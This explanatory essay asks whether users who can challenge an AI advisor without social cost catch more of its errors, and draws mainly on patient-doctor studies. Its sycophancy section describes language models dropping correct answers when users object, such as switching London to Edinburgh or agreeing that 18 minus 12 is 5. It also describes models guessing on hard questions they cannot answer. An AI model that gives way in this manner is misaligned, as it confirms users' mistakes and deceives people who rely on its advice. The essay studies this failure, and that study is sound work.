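# Does making it easier to challenge an AI advisor help people catch its errors?

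## What does it mean to challenge an advisor, and what does it cost?

User oversight means questioning, correcting or rejecting advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many people now take medical, legal and financial questions to chatbots, often with no expert beside them, and some of the answers are wrong. People can check a human expert in the same way, but patients often keep their doubts about a doctor's advice to themselves, partly because disagreeing can cause offence. Users can't offend a chatbot, so they might speak up more and catch more of its mistakes. But objecting can also make the advice worse, because a chatbot may drop a correct answer when a user challenges it.

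### One prescription, two advisors

A doctor prescribes amoxicillin for a patient's sinus infection. Years ago the patient got a rash after taking penicillin, and she half remembers that the two drugs are related (amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin). She could ask a question, such as "Is this anything like penicillin?" She could state her disagreement by saying "I don't think I should take this." Or she could reject the advice, either by telling the doctor or by never collecting the pills.

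A patient who asks the question doesn't dispute the doctor's judgement, and he can correct it without embarrassment. If she says she disagrees, she sets her judgement against his. If she silently rejects the prescription, they both avoid an awkward minute, but the doctor never hears about the rash. He can't switch her to another drug or explain that he has read her record and concluded that the rash was not an allergy, so she doesn't find out whether the prescription was right.

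Now suppose the patient types the same symptoms into a chatbot, and it recommends amoxicillin. She has the same doubt and the same ways of acting on it, but there is nobody to offend. She can ask her question five different ways, at midnight, without worrying that she will be treated more coldly next time. But she knows no more about pharmacology than she did before. If she had never heard that amoxicillin is a penicillin, she would have no doubt to raise with either advisor.

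A challenge is any act that puts advice in doubt in front of the advisor, from asking for reasons to saying that the advice is wrong. Someone who silently rejects advice is exercising oversight without challenging the advisor. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted real chatbot conversations similarly. In their invented example, a chatbot cites an official notice and says an application is due on Friday. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, in their narrower use of the word. They call both scrutiny. In 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, an AI classifier labelled 28.7% of the replies as scrutiny and the rest as accepting. The records contain only what users typed, so someone who looked the answer up elsewhere and then carried on counts as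 having accepted it.

Challenges also differ in what they aim at. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, distinguish six targets, which fit the prescription well enough:

- the truth of the claim ("That's wrong")
- the evidence for it ("What is that based on?")
- the advisor's competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- its fit with established knowledge ("That contradicts the standard guidance")
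- the advisor's right to advise ("You're not qualified to tell me this")
- the harm the advice could do ("This could hurt someone")

Some of these challenges are much harder to make to a doctor than others. Alnasser and colleagues draw on the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who described challenges to authority as face-threatening acts, or acts that threaten a person's public self-image. Telling a doctor he is not qualified threatens his face much more than asking him for evidence does, and the patient may need his goodwill later.

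### What the person pays

Social cost is what a person expects to lose in goodwill, standing or care by challenging an advisor. This expectation is enough to keep a patient quiet, even if the doctor would have welcomed the question. Switching from a doctor to a chatbot removes most of this cost, but three other costs remain.

Challenging an advisor takes time and mental effort, even when the advisor is a perfectly patient chatbot. Biswas and Lin draw on research on information foraging, in which people decide whether to look for evidence by weighing the time and effort it takes. A user with one quick question may reasonably decide not to spend ten minutes tracing a source. Judging advice is also tiring. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, 2026) studied AI advisors that sometimes withhold their advice. Users who saw themselves as experts accepted more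 of the advice when the system stayed silent some of the time, while other users tended to accept less. Wolczynski attributes the difference to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own judgement, which the silences seem to have reduced for the self-described experts.

The last thing a person needs to challenge an advisor is knowledge, which is often the hardest requirement to meet because it cannot be acquired on the spot. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. Users did not always notice, and in two cases a user who had several responses to choose from picked the one with the most mistakes.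 But one user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing and challenging the chatbot until it produced a fabrication that the user recognised. Twelve responses are far too few to give an error rate, but they suggest that the comics expert had more knowledge than the other users, rather than more courage.

### Four steps from a doubt to a better decision

For a challenge to catch an error, four things have to happen in order.

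1. **Noticing.** Something about the advice strikes the person as wrong, or at least as worth asking about.
2. **Speaking up.** The person puts the doubt to the advisor.
3. **Response.** The advisor corrects the advice, defends it, or gives way.
4. **Decision.** The person settles on what to do.

Lowering the social cost of a challenge directly affects only whether people speak up about the problems they notice. Suppose an advisor gives 100 pieces of wrong advice, and the people who receive them notice something wrong in 20. Social cost keeps half of those people quiet, so the advisor hears 10 challenges. It corrects its advice in 8 of those cases, and all 8 people follow the correction. If there were no social cost, all 20 people would speak up, and at the same rate of correction the advisor would fix 16 errors. Fixing twice as many errors is a worthwhile improvement, but the 80 that nobody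 noticed would remain.

The steps can feed back into one another. A patient who asks "Why this one?" out of curiosity may hear a reason that makes no sense for her, and only then realise that something is wrong. Making questions easier to ask can therefore help people notice more errors, but only indirectly, and only if they can tell a bad reason from a good one. A patient can also skip the middle steps by quietly leaving the pills at the pharmacy. She may make the right decision, but without anything the doctor could have told her.

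*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) supports this emphasis on noticing. It sets four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. The person must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to bring themselves to act (self-control), and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). The patient in the surgery can refuse the drug and wants to stay well. If she suspects the allergy but says nothing, her difficulty fits best under self-control. A chatbot makes that condition easier to meet but does little to improve epistemic access.

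That literature, however, is mostly about people assigned to oversee AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. They say an organisation has to assign people to this role and train them for it. One example is a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool. Nobody has assigned or trained a patient who asks an AI for advice at home, yet she may be the only check on that advice. Gaube and colleagues say that how well overseers detect errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Of these, the ordinary user is likely to be weakest on capability.

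### Automation bias and sycophancy

Two well-known problems can break the chain even when speaking up costs nothing.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. Examples include a driver who follows a satnav's directions down a farm track and a clerk who misses a mistake because the software raised no warning. When this leads someone to follow wrong AI advice, researchers call it over-reliance. Automation bias mainly keeps people from noticing errors, because people who aren't looking for errors rarely find any. It can also affect the decision that follows, when the AI's fluent second answer removes a doubt it should have strengthened. Automation bias has very little to do with politeness, since a user who feels entirely free to contradict a chatbot may never see a reason to.

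Sycophancy is a fault on the AI's side, and the harm occurs in its response. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), AI researchers usually call language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, sycophantic if they adapt their output to please users even when the result is flawed or incorrect. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a very simple case. A user says that 18 minus 12 is 5, and the model, which would otherwise have answered 6, agrees. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, the sycophancy follows a challenge. A model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user calls this completely false, and the model apologises and names Edinburgh.

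A warm or apologetic tone does not make a reply sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses the word only for cases where the model gives up its independent judgement to side with the user, and excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement on their own. If the patient points out her allergy and the chatbot apologises and suggests another drug, the exchange may look just like the one about London, but here the challenge has done what oversight is meant to do. Anyone counting challenges has to know which answer was right to tell the two exchanges apart.

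Part of the cause is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, a model learns to produce answers that human raters approve of. Raters can approve of an answer because it is right or because it is agreeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the method effective but warns that pushing too hard for human approval can make models sycophantic.

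### Are there still errors to catch?

All this matters more because some of the best chatbots still make mistakes and do not reliably admit when they don't know something. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November release from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The model is one of the strongest available to the public, and the same release ranks it second among all models on factual accuracy.

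The firm's page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the 59% as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means it answered about 21 of the other 35 wrongly and was partly right or declined to answer on the remaining 14. Its error rate across the whole test would be about 21%, not 59%. Even that would overstate how often it errs in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes questions that only an expert in the field could be expected to answer. The models get no web search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if confident.

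The figure describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. It guesses more often than not, despite an instruction to abstain when unsure. Other models can guess far less often, and Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% on the same measure. This matters for oversight because a model that guesses on expert questions makes its errors where a user without expertise is least likely to notice them.

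### Two expectations about freer challenge

One might expect more challenges to leave fewer errors uncorrected. People keep doubts to themselves, and some of those doubts are correct. If doubts were easier to voice, people would raise more of them, including the correct ones. A doctor may hear a challenge as an accusation and become defensive, whereas a chatbot has no reputation to protect in front of the patient and can review its reasoning as often as she likes. An unfounded doubt need not do any harm either, because it should only lead the chatbot to explain its correct advice better.

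The rival expectation is that if people challenge an AI more freely, it will mostly just agree with them more. The social risk of objecting holds back bad objections as well as good ones, and if an advisor is usually right, most of the answers people could object to are right. A doctor who is sure of a prescription will often stand by it when a patient wrongly objects, probably helped by professional pride, but a model trained on approval has been pushed toward giving in. If the AI endorses the patient's mistake, she may become more confident in it than she was before. People also don't reserve their objections for wrong answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users pushed back more when the assistant had disagreed with them than when it had sided with them, whether or not an AI judge rated the assistant's position correct.

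Both expectations can hold for the same chatbot, on different questions or with different users. Which one holds overall depends on whether users doubt wrong answers more often than right ones, and on whether the AI changes its answer for good reasons or merely because someone objected. The second factor varies widely between models. When Alnasser and colleagues put scripted objections to 14 models, the share of replies abandoning the original claim ranged from 0.8% to 40% across models.

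## Why do people hold back from challenging a human advisor?

We can expect people to challenge an AI more freely than a human expert only if social concerns keep them from challenging the expert. Surveys of patients suggest that such concerns do hold them back. Patients fear offending the doctor, but they also have other reasons for staying quiet, some of which have little to do with the doctor's feelings.

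### Patients will ask, but few will disagree

*Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions* (Adams, Elwyn and colleagues, 2012) asked 1,340 members of an online panel to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. All of them were over 40 and had seen a doctor in the past year. The choice was preference-sensitive, meaning several options were reasonable and the best one depended on what the patient cared about. Such choices are the standard case for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. Almost 70% of participants wanted to decide that way.

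Nearly all participants could see themselves asking a doctor questions (93.1%) and discussing their preferences (94.0%), but only 14.0% would voice disagreement if the doctor recommended something that went against those preferences. Most (79.0%) felt capable of disagreeing, but only 14.0% thought it was socially acceptable and only 15.2% thought it would lead to a good outcome.

A likely reason for the gap is that asking a question, like the one about penicillin, or stating a preference doesn't dispute the doctor's judgement. If a patient says she would hate to take pills for the rest of her life, the doctor can still weigh that as he sees fit. Questions can catch some errors, but if the doctor answers one and is still wrong, the patient has to disagree with him openly, and few patients expect to do that.

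The 14.0% figure does not mean that everyone else was firmly resolved to stay silent. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted an average of 5 or more as willing, so someone who was undecided and chose the midpoint counted as unwilling. The researchers used the same cut-off for asking questions, so the gap between the two is real.

Among the people who would not disagree, 51.5% worried that disagreeing might interfere with getting the care they wanted, 47.2% feared being seen as a difficult patient, and 40.0% thought it would damage the relationship. One person could have all three fears, and Adams and colleagues don't report the overlap, so anywhere from none to nearly half of these patients could have had none of the fears. Age, race, education, income and illness did not predict who would keep quiet. Patients who preferred to make their own medical decisions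 were twice as likely to say they would disagree.

These findings come from a convenience sample of people imagining a consultation. Respondents who expected to stay silent might well object if a real drug were making them ill, and some who expected to object might lose their nerve in front of the doctor. The scenario also contained no mistake. Patients are the authority on whether they like a recommended treatment, but raising a suspected error means disputing the doctor's expertise, which is harder even though they have a better reason to speak up.

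In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults what they had ever avoided telling a clinician in real consultations. In a sample with an average age of 36, 45.7% had at some point hidden their disagreement with a recommendation, as had 31.4% of a second sample aged 50 and over. Disagreement was the most commonly hidden of seven kinds of information in both samples, ahead of an unhealthy diet or skipped medication. Both shares are well below the other survey's 86%, but the results don't conflict, because people who had never disagreed with a clinician had nothing to hide. Levy and colleagues did not ask how many had disagreed and said so.

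### What patients say they are afraid of

Adams and colleagues, including Dominick Frosch, wrote their questions after listening to patients in focus groups. Frosch and colleagues describe those discussions in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles* (2012). Forty-eight people took part in six sessions in the San Francisco Bay Area. They wanted to share decisions with their doctors but felt they had to defer during the consultation, and some described doctors as authoritarian.

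Patients worried mainly about what would happen after they challenged a doctor. Frosch, May and colleagues (2011) report in *Encounters With "Gods on Their High Thrones in Heaven"*, an earlier account of the same research, that patients feared retribution for being difficult and expected worse care if they seemed too assertive. One 64-year-old man, whom O'Reilly (2012) quotes in *Some patients fear speaking up will upset their doctors*, wondered whether a doctor he had crossed would resent it and "lower the quality of my treatment". A passage from the study quoted on the blog Health Populi links this fear to future visits, since patients knew they might have to come back and felt dependent on the doctor's goodwill.

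Forty-eight people can't show how common such fears are, and the survey isn't fully independent confirmation, because the researchers built it from what these groups had told them. The groups are informative mainly because their members ought to find it easier than most people to contradict a doctor. According to O'Reilly, nearly all of them had at least some college education and about 40% had an income of $100,000 or more.

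Many of the patients worked around the problem by looking up their options outside their appointments, often without telling the doctor, or by bringing a relative to help them talk. Those who kept their research to themselves were checking the advice without challenging it, so the doctor could not correct anything they had misread.

Levy and colleagues asked people why they had withheld information, and pooled the answers across all seven kinds of information. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, but the survey did not offer that answer for withheld disagreement. Among the reasons that could apply to disagreement, people did not want to seem difficult (50.8% of the time in the younger sample and 38.1% in the older one), take up more of the clinician's time (45.2% and 35.9%) or seem stupid (37.6% and 30.6%). About a third of the time, they did not want the information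 in their medical record. Less often, they wanted the clinician to like them (20.6% and 16.0%).

People in worse health were more likely to have withheld something from a doctor. This fits the idea that patients who depend most on their doctor have the most to lose by annoying the doctor, but sicker people also see doctors more often and so have more chances to withhold something.

Other patients keep quiet because they believe the doctor knows best. In *Shared decision-making in Cervical Cancer Care at Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital* (2026), a study from Addis Ababa, a 42-year-old patient said that people in her society grow up thinking physicians know better than they do what is good for them. An oncologist there recalled a patient who took offence at being given a choice between chemotherapy and radiation therapy, because she thought a competent doctor would know which was better.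 Telling a frightened patient that disagreement is welcome can reassure her, but it might have lowered this woman's opinion of her doctor.

Doctors' behaviour can also discourage people from challenging them. In *Shared decision-making between patients and healthcare providers at rural health facilities* (2025), a study from eastern Uganda, one patient said health workers were rude and quarrelsome, so patients could not express their views freely. Even polite doctors may leave little room for objections. O'Reilly cites a 1999 study of more than 1,000 recorded consultations, which included 3,552 decisions. Fewer than 10% of the discussions covered everything the researchers thought an informed decision needed, such as the alternatives, risks and uncertainties.

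### The worry about seeming to accuse

A patient may also keep quiet for the doctor's sake, or to avoid an awkward moment. Insinuation anxiety is the worry that rejecting advice will signal distrust of the advisor. Suppose a doctor discloses a conflict of interest by telling a patient that he earns a fee if she joins a clinical trial. Before, she could have refused for any number of reasons, such as disliking risk, but now her refusal may sound as though she thinks he would let money sway his advice. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, who study conflicts of interest, tested for insinuation anxiety in four experiments published in 2019.

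In the first three experiments, participants imagined consulting a doctor. They listened to a recording of him recommending one of two options, then rated on five-point scales how much they trusted him, how much they worried that he would take a refusal as a sign that they thought he was biased, and how likely they were to follow his advice.

| Experiment and condition | Trust | Insinuation anxiety | Likely to follow advice |
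|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** No disclosure | 4.02 | 2.41 | 3.48 |
| Doctor discloses a referral fee | 3.68 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| **2.** No disclosure | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Doctor discloses a payment | 3.41 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Doctor discloses because the law requires it | 3.47 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Clinic discloses on a printed sheet | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
| **3.** No disclosure | 3.63 | 1.98 | 3.01 |
| Doctor says he has nothing to gain | 3.86 | 1.71 | 3.07 |
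| Doctor discloses a small career interest | 3.24 | 2.32 | 2.69 |
| Doctor discloses a large career interest | 3.17 | 2.37 | 2.51 |

In Experiment 1, with 112 people, the doctor recommended a clinical trial over a standard drug. For half the participants, he added one sentence disclosing a referral fee. Those participants trusted him less and felt more insinuation anxiety. They were also slightly less willing to follow his advice, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers think the two effects cancelled out, with distrust pushing people to refuse and anxiety pushing them to comply. Their statistical analysis fits that account, but average willingness would also have stayed about the same if neither feeling had much influence on the choice.

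Experiment 2 had 785 participants and varied who revealed the conflict of interest. In one scenario, the doctor recommended a colonoscopy earlier than the guidelines advise and was paid for each one he performed. In the other, he recommended surgery at a distant centre that he partly owned. Telling participants that the law obliged him to disclose made no difference. When the receptionist instead handed over a disclosure sheet from the clinic's director before the appointment, trust fell about as much as when the doctor disclosed the conflict himself, but anxiety rose less and people were less willing to follow his advice.

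The sheet helps because the doctor hasn't just raised the payment himself. He may not be thinking about it, or may not know that the patient has read about it, so she can decline without seeming to respond to an admission from him. A legally required disclosure doesn't have this effect, because he still tells her in person just before she refuses. However, the sheet reduced anxiety only modestly. Anxiety was still higher than with no disclosure, and it was not statistically significantly lower than with an ordinary personal disclosure (p = 0.09), though it was significantly lower than with a legally required one (p = 0.03).

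For Experiment 3, the researchers recruited 485 university alumni and changed the doctor's interest from financial to professional. He needed patients for his own trial so that he could publish the results. Anxiety rose again, and it fell below the baseline when he said he had nothing to gain. A large interest caused no more anxiety than a small one, but this was a weak test because a separate group rated the "small" interest at 5.4 out of 7 and the "large" one at 5.8.

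Without a disclosure, average insinuation anxiety was between 1.98 and 2.41 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Most people in an ordinary consultation were not very worried about seeming to call the doctor biased, and suggesting that a doctor made an honest mistake is a less shameful accusation than suggesting a bribe. Insinuation anxiety is probably most likely to keep people from speaking up when they already have a reason to suspect the advisor's motives.

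### Refusing a favour

Disclosure can also press people to comply in a second way, because an advisor who mentions his bonus may seem to be asking for it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of walking past a beggar. People feel it because they don't want to seem unhelpful, whereas insinuation anxiety comes from not wanting to seem distrustful. In the imagined consultations, disclosure raised insinuation anxiety in both Experiments 2 and 3, but participants' wish to help the doctor fell in Experiment 2 and did not change in Experiment 3.

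The 2013 experiments were about favours, and they show that people's choices depended heavily on what the advisor knew. Strangers met in pairs, and one advised the other on which of two dice lotteries to take. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, but the advisor earned a reward only if the other person chose B. In the first experiment, 42% chose B when the advisor did not disclose this reward, and 76% did when the advisor disclosed it. The effect was no weaker with a top prize of a $50 voucher, when the figures were 30% and 75%.

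In a later round, every chooser knew about the reward. When the advisor had disclosed it in person, 77% took the worse lottery. When the choosers learned of it from their instructions, 60% took the worse lottery if they knew the advisor was aware of this, and 43% did if the advisor didn't know they had been told. The advisor stood to gain the same amount each time, so the differences came from what a refusal would communicate, not from generosity.

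Privacy also helped. In another round, 71% of choosers took the worse lottery in front of an advisor who had disclosed the reward, but only 41% still wanted it when they could choose again after the advisor left. Some pressure remained in private. Among people who made their only choice in private, 42% took the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. The advisor would still learn the result days later from whether a voucher arrived.

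### The ferry experiment

The fourth insinuation experiment took place on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A middle-aged man in business casual clothes, working for the researchers, paid 253 passengers $5 each to fill in a short survey. They could keep the $5 or swap it for a mystery lottery that paid between $0 and $10, and $4.72 on average. He received 50 cents each time a passenger chose the lottery.

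When the advisor gave no advice, 8% of the passengers chose the lottery (5 of 61). When he recommended it, 20% did (14 of 70), and when he also warned that it carried some risk, 17% did (10 of 60). When he recommended it after disclosing his bonus, 42% did (26 of 62). Sah reports the same 8%, 20% and 42% in her Los Angeles Times article, *Why you find it so hard to resist taking bad advice*, which confirms that they come from the ferry experiment and not the dice lotteries.

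Sah explains the 42% by insinuation anxiety. Passengers distrusted the man but were uncomfortable implying that he was biased. The detailed results only partly support this. Anxiety rose from 2.59 to 2.89 on a seven-point scale, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). The change in behaviour came almost entirely from women, 15% of whom chose the lottery after a plain recommendation and 47% after the disclosure. For men the figures were 32% and 29%. The women's anxiety did rise clearly, but so did the pressure they felt to help the man, so the ferry study can't separate the fear of insulting him from the wish to do him a favour. The researchers had not predicted a difference between men and women, and the same man gave all the advice.

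The passengers also gave up only 28 cents on average by complying, which many people would pay to avoid an awkward moment. But the experiment may help explain why behaviour changed on the ferry and not in the imagined consultations. The researchers argue that people who imagine a conversation underestimate how uncomfortable refusing will feel. If so, some of the 14.0% who told Adams and colleagues that they would disagree may not do so in a real consultation.

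Later research has tested these ideas only indirectly. In 2019 Sah repeated an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and also found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving advice. But that experiment measured how people used the advice in making estimates, not whether they feared giving offence. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues randomly assigned 1,903 hospital outpatients to receive or not receive a written disclosure. They measured attendance, trust and knowledge of the conflicts, so it remains unclear whether patients felt able to refuse a recommendation.

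### Advisors do mind

People's fear of annoying an advisor has some basis. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) found across nine studies that advisors penalised people who disregarded their advice, and that experts reacted especially strongly. Advisors also thought less of people who had consulted someone else, because they expected those people to ignore their advice. Advisors tend to think they are giving direction, while the people asking tend to think they are collecting information.

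Journals have retracted other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, over doubts about their data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #33*, a public record of where this paper's data came from, her four co-authors say that she was not involved in collecting any of it.

A patient who explains her doubts about advice may get a warmer reception than one who ignores it, because questioning is less blunt, but she can't be sure of that beforehand. Frosch told O'Reilly that most physicians are probably unaware that patients are afraid to disagree, and urged them to tell patients outright that it is safe. Some hospitals have tried to make speaking up easier.

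### Feelings, memory and power

The fear of worse care depends on the advisor controlling something the person will need later, as a doctor controls the next appointment or referral. A stranger on a train who gives medical advice may be deeply offended by a challenge but can't make the person's care worse. This fear was the most common of the three that Adams and colleagues measured, and it came up throughout the focus groups.

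A patient's reputation for being difficult depends on someone remembering it or writing it down. A clinician she has never met may read a note in her medical record and treat her differently because of it.

Insinuation anxiety requires neither. The man on the ferry had no power over the passengers' future and would probably never see them again. He only had to be able to understand what a refusal implied and be hurt by it. The panhandler effect requires an advisor with something to gain, and it weakens when the advisor can't tell that a refusal is aimed at him.

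People would still defer if all three were gone. The patient in Addis Ababa who took offence at being given a choice thought that choosing was the doctor's job, and she doesn't seem to have been afraid of her doctor. She might well think the same of any advisor, human or machine, that seemed to know more than she did.

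## When patients are helped to question their doctors, are more errors caught?

Researchers have given patients lists of questions to take to appointments, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England has given them a phone number to call when they think nobody on the ward is listening. At best, the lists lead patients to ask slightly more questions. Trials of the lists have mostly measured participation, memory and mood, which are poor guides to whether anyone caught a mistake. The phone line has led to changes in treatment for many patients whose condition was getting worse, but nobody knows how many similar patients it missed, or how many of those changes would have happened anyway.

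### Seventeen questions for an oncologist

A question prompt sheet is a list of suggested questions that a patient receives before a consultation. In *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (2001), Brown, Butow and colleagues tested one with 318 cancer patients in Sydney who were seeing an oncologist for the first time. About half, chosen at random, got the sheet 15 to 20 minutes beforehand. It listed 17 common questions, such as "Will I get better?", and left space for the patient's own.

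The researchers also randomised the nine oncologists. Some consulted as usual, without knowing which patients had a sheet. The others knew, and when a patient had a sheet, these oncologists stressed that questions were important, promised to answer as well as they could, and went through the sheet item by item. If patients keep quiet because they worry about seeming difficult, this invitation ought to help, because it comes from the person whose reaction they fear.

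| | No sheet | Sheet, doctor consults as usual | Sheet, doctor encourages questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 158 | 79 | 81 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.1 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Average length of consultation (minutes) | 32.1 | 34.4 | 28.5 |
| Median anxiety score just afterwards | 32 | 37 | 31 |
| Share of the doctor's information recalled | not given | 44% | 52% |

Patients asked about 11 questions each, whether or not they had a sheet and whether or not the doctor encouraged them. The sheet did seem to change what they asked about. 48% of patients with a sheet asked at least one question about their prognosis, compared with 39% of those without, although the difference was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and similar factors (p = 0.058). Doctors also told patients with a sheet slightly more about their prognosis. Prognosis is hard to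 raise with an oncologist, and some patients may have felt more able to ask about it because they saw the question in print.

Patients who had a question sheet but saw an unprepared doctor were more anxious afterwards than everyone else, though the difference was gone about a week later. They may have been more anxious because they had just read 17 questions about their cancer, some of them frightening, and then met a doctor who didn't know they had read them. Patients whose doctor went through the sheet with them were no more anxious than patients who had never seen it.

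Brown and colleagues conclude that the sheet lengthens consultations if doctors ignore it and shortens them if they use it. The evidence for this is weaker than a trial with 318 patients would suggest, because only nine doctors were divided between the group that encouraged questions and the group that didn't. The medical oncologists averaged 38.9 minutes per consultation and the radiation oncologists 23.3, a much bigger gap than any in the table. More of the faster doctors could have been put in the encouraging group by chance, and the paper doesn't say how the two specialties were split. Patients without a sheet saw doctors from both groups, and their average of 32.1 minutes is close to the midpoint between the two groups' averages for patients with a sheet. This is roughly what we would expect if the encouraging doctors were simply faster and the sheet made no difference to the time.

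The same doubt applies to the improvement in recall. Patients with an encouraging doctor remembered 52% of what he had told them, compared with 44% for patients who had only the sheet. In a further analysis, the benefit appeared among men but not women, which the researchers found hard to explain.

Encouraging patients to ask questions without preparing their doctors can also go badly. Brown and colleagues describe a 1977 study by Roter, in which a psychologist coached general practice patients to ask questions. The patients asked more, but they also had more negative exchanges with their doctors, a consequence that other patients fear.

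### About one extra question

Later trials found slightly better results for question-asking. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials with 2,678 patients. In the nine trials that counted questions, prompt sheets raised the number by an average of 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.48), so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice that estimate.

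When Brown and colleagues planned their trial, they expected patients to ask 5.5 questions on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients differ from one another) of 4.5. By that estimate, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations is about one extra question per consultation. They designed the trial to detect two extra questions, so it could easily have missed an effect this small.

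When the sheet came with instructions, the effect was 0.31, or about 1.4 extra questions on the same spread. Instructions here include both explaining the sheet to the patient and getting the doctor to endorse it. Sheets handed over without instructions had no statistically significant effect. The instructions may well have made the difference, but these results don't establish that, because an effect can be significant in one group of trials and not in another even when its size is similar in both.

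The way the review classifies the trials is also doubtful. Han and colleagues list the 2001 trial under sheets without instructions, although doctors went through the sheet with half of the patients who received one. They instead attribute that kind of endorsement to a 1999 trial by the same group. According to Brown and colleagues, doctors took no part in the 1999 intervention, which paired the sheet with coaching. The overall result is also fragile, because leaving out any one of six trials changed the conclusion about the number of questions.

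Research on other illnesses has had similar results. *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?* (Shepherd, Barratt and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 33 randomised trials and more than 8,000 patients, in which patients given lists of questions asked more questions. *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* (Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 57 studies, about three-fifths of them on cancer, and found that 88% reported at least one benefit. That is a generous test, because many studies measure a long list of outcomes and one of them will often improve by luck. The reviewers also didn't assess the quality of the studies, which reviews of this type don't have to do.

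Patients said it was easier to use a list of questions when a doctor encouraged them, and harder when they thought clinicians disliked questions. Some also said there was no time to ask, or that the clinician couldn't answer. A printed list can't address any of these obstacles without the clinician's cooperation.

### Questions that could expose a mistake

One extra question may be enough if it is the right one, but the 17 questions on the Sydney sheet were not written to test the doctor's judgement. A patient who asks "What treatment will I need?" assumes that the doctor will choose correctly. The sheet has no questions about what the alternatives are, why the doctor prefers one of them, or how sure he is. If he had misread a scan and thought the cancer had spread when it hadn't, a patient could ask all 17 questions and get wrong answers that were consistent with each other.

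Shepherd and colleagues tested a shorter list whose questions get closer to the doctor's reasoning. Patients ask what their options are, what benefits and harms each option could have, and how likely each benefit or harm is for them. They can also ask what will happen if they do nothing.

The patient with the sinus infection could ask these questions without knowing that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. If she asks about possible harms, the doctor will probably mention allergic reactions, and she may then tell him about the rash she once got from penicillin.

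In the study, patients in the waiting room of an Australian family planning clinic watched a four-minute video about the three questions. Of the 121 who completed a questionnaire after their consultation, 69% said they had asked at least one of the questions and 29% said all three. Among the 63 who had a decision to make, 87% had asked at least one. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have asked anyway, and several of the patients interviewed said the questions resembled the ones they normally asked. These patients were also unusually ready to speak up. Sixty percent had been to university, and 45% wanted the main say in decisions about their care.

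An earlier controlled trial by the same group gives better evidence that the questions change what doctors do. The researchers sent trained actors, posing as patients, to doctors who didn't know they were actors. When the actors asked the three questions, the doctors gave more information about the options and their benefits and harms, and involved the actors more in the consultation.

The same method would suit a study of errors well. Because an actor presents an invented illness, the researchers know in advance which treatments would be sensible and which would be dangerous. They could count how often doctors recommend a bad treatment, and how often the patient's questions lead them to change their minds. They would also have to count how often doctors drop a good recommendation because the patient seems unhappy with it.

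### A well-informed patient can still get the wrong treatment

Han and colleagues found that prompt sheets increased shared decision-making by 0.33 standard deviations, though only two trials had measured it. Patients whose sheets came with instructions felt more capable of making decisions, by 0.45 standard deviations. Satisfaction with the consultation didn't change. Across all the trials, researchers used 29 scales and questionnaires, which Han and colleagues group under communication, decision-making and psychological status.

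A patient can do well on all of these and still leave with the wrong treatment. Suppose a doctor misreads a biopsy and diagnoses a cancer the patient doesn't have. He explains surgery and radiation clearly, asks what matters to her, and helps her choose. She understands everything he said and takes a full part in the decision, but she needs neither treatment. Another doctor might read the biopsy correctly, tell her brusquely that she can go home, and score badly on involving her.

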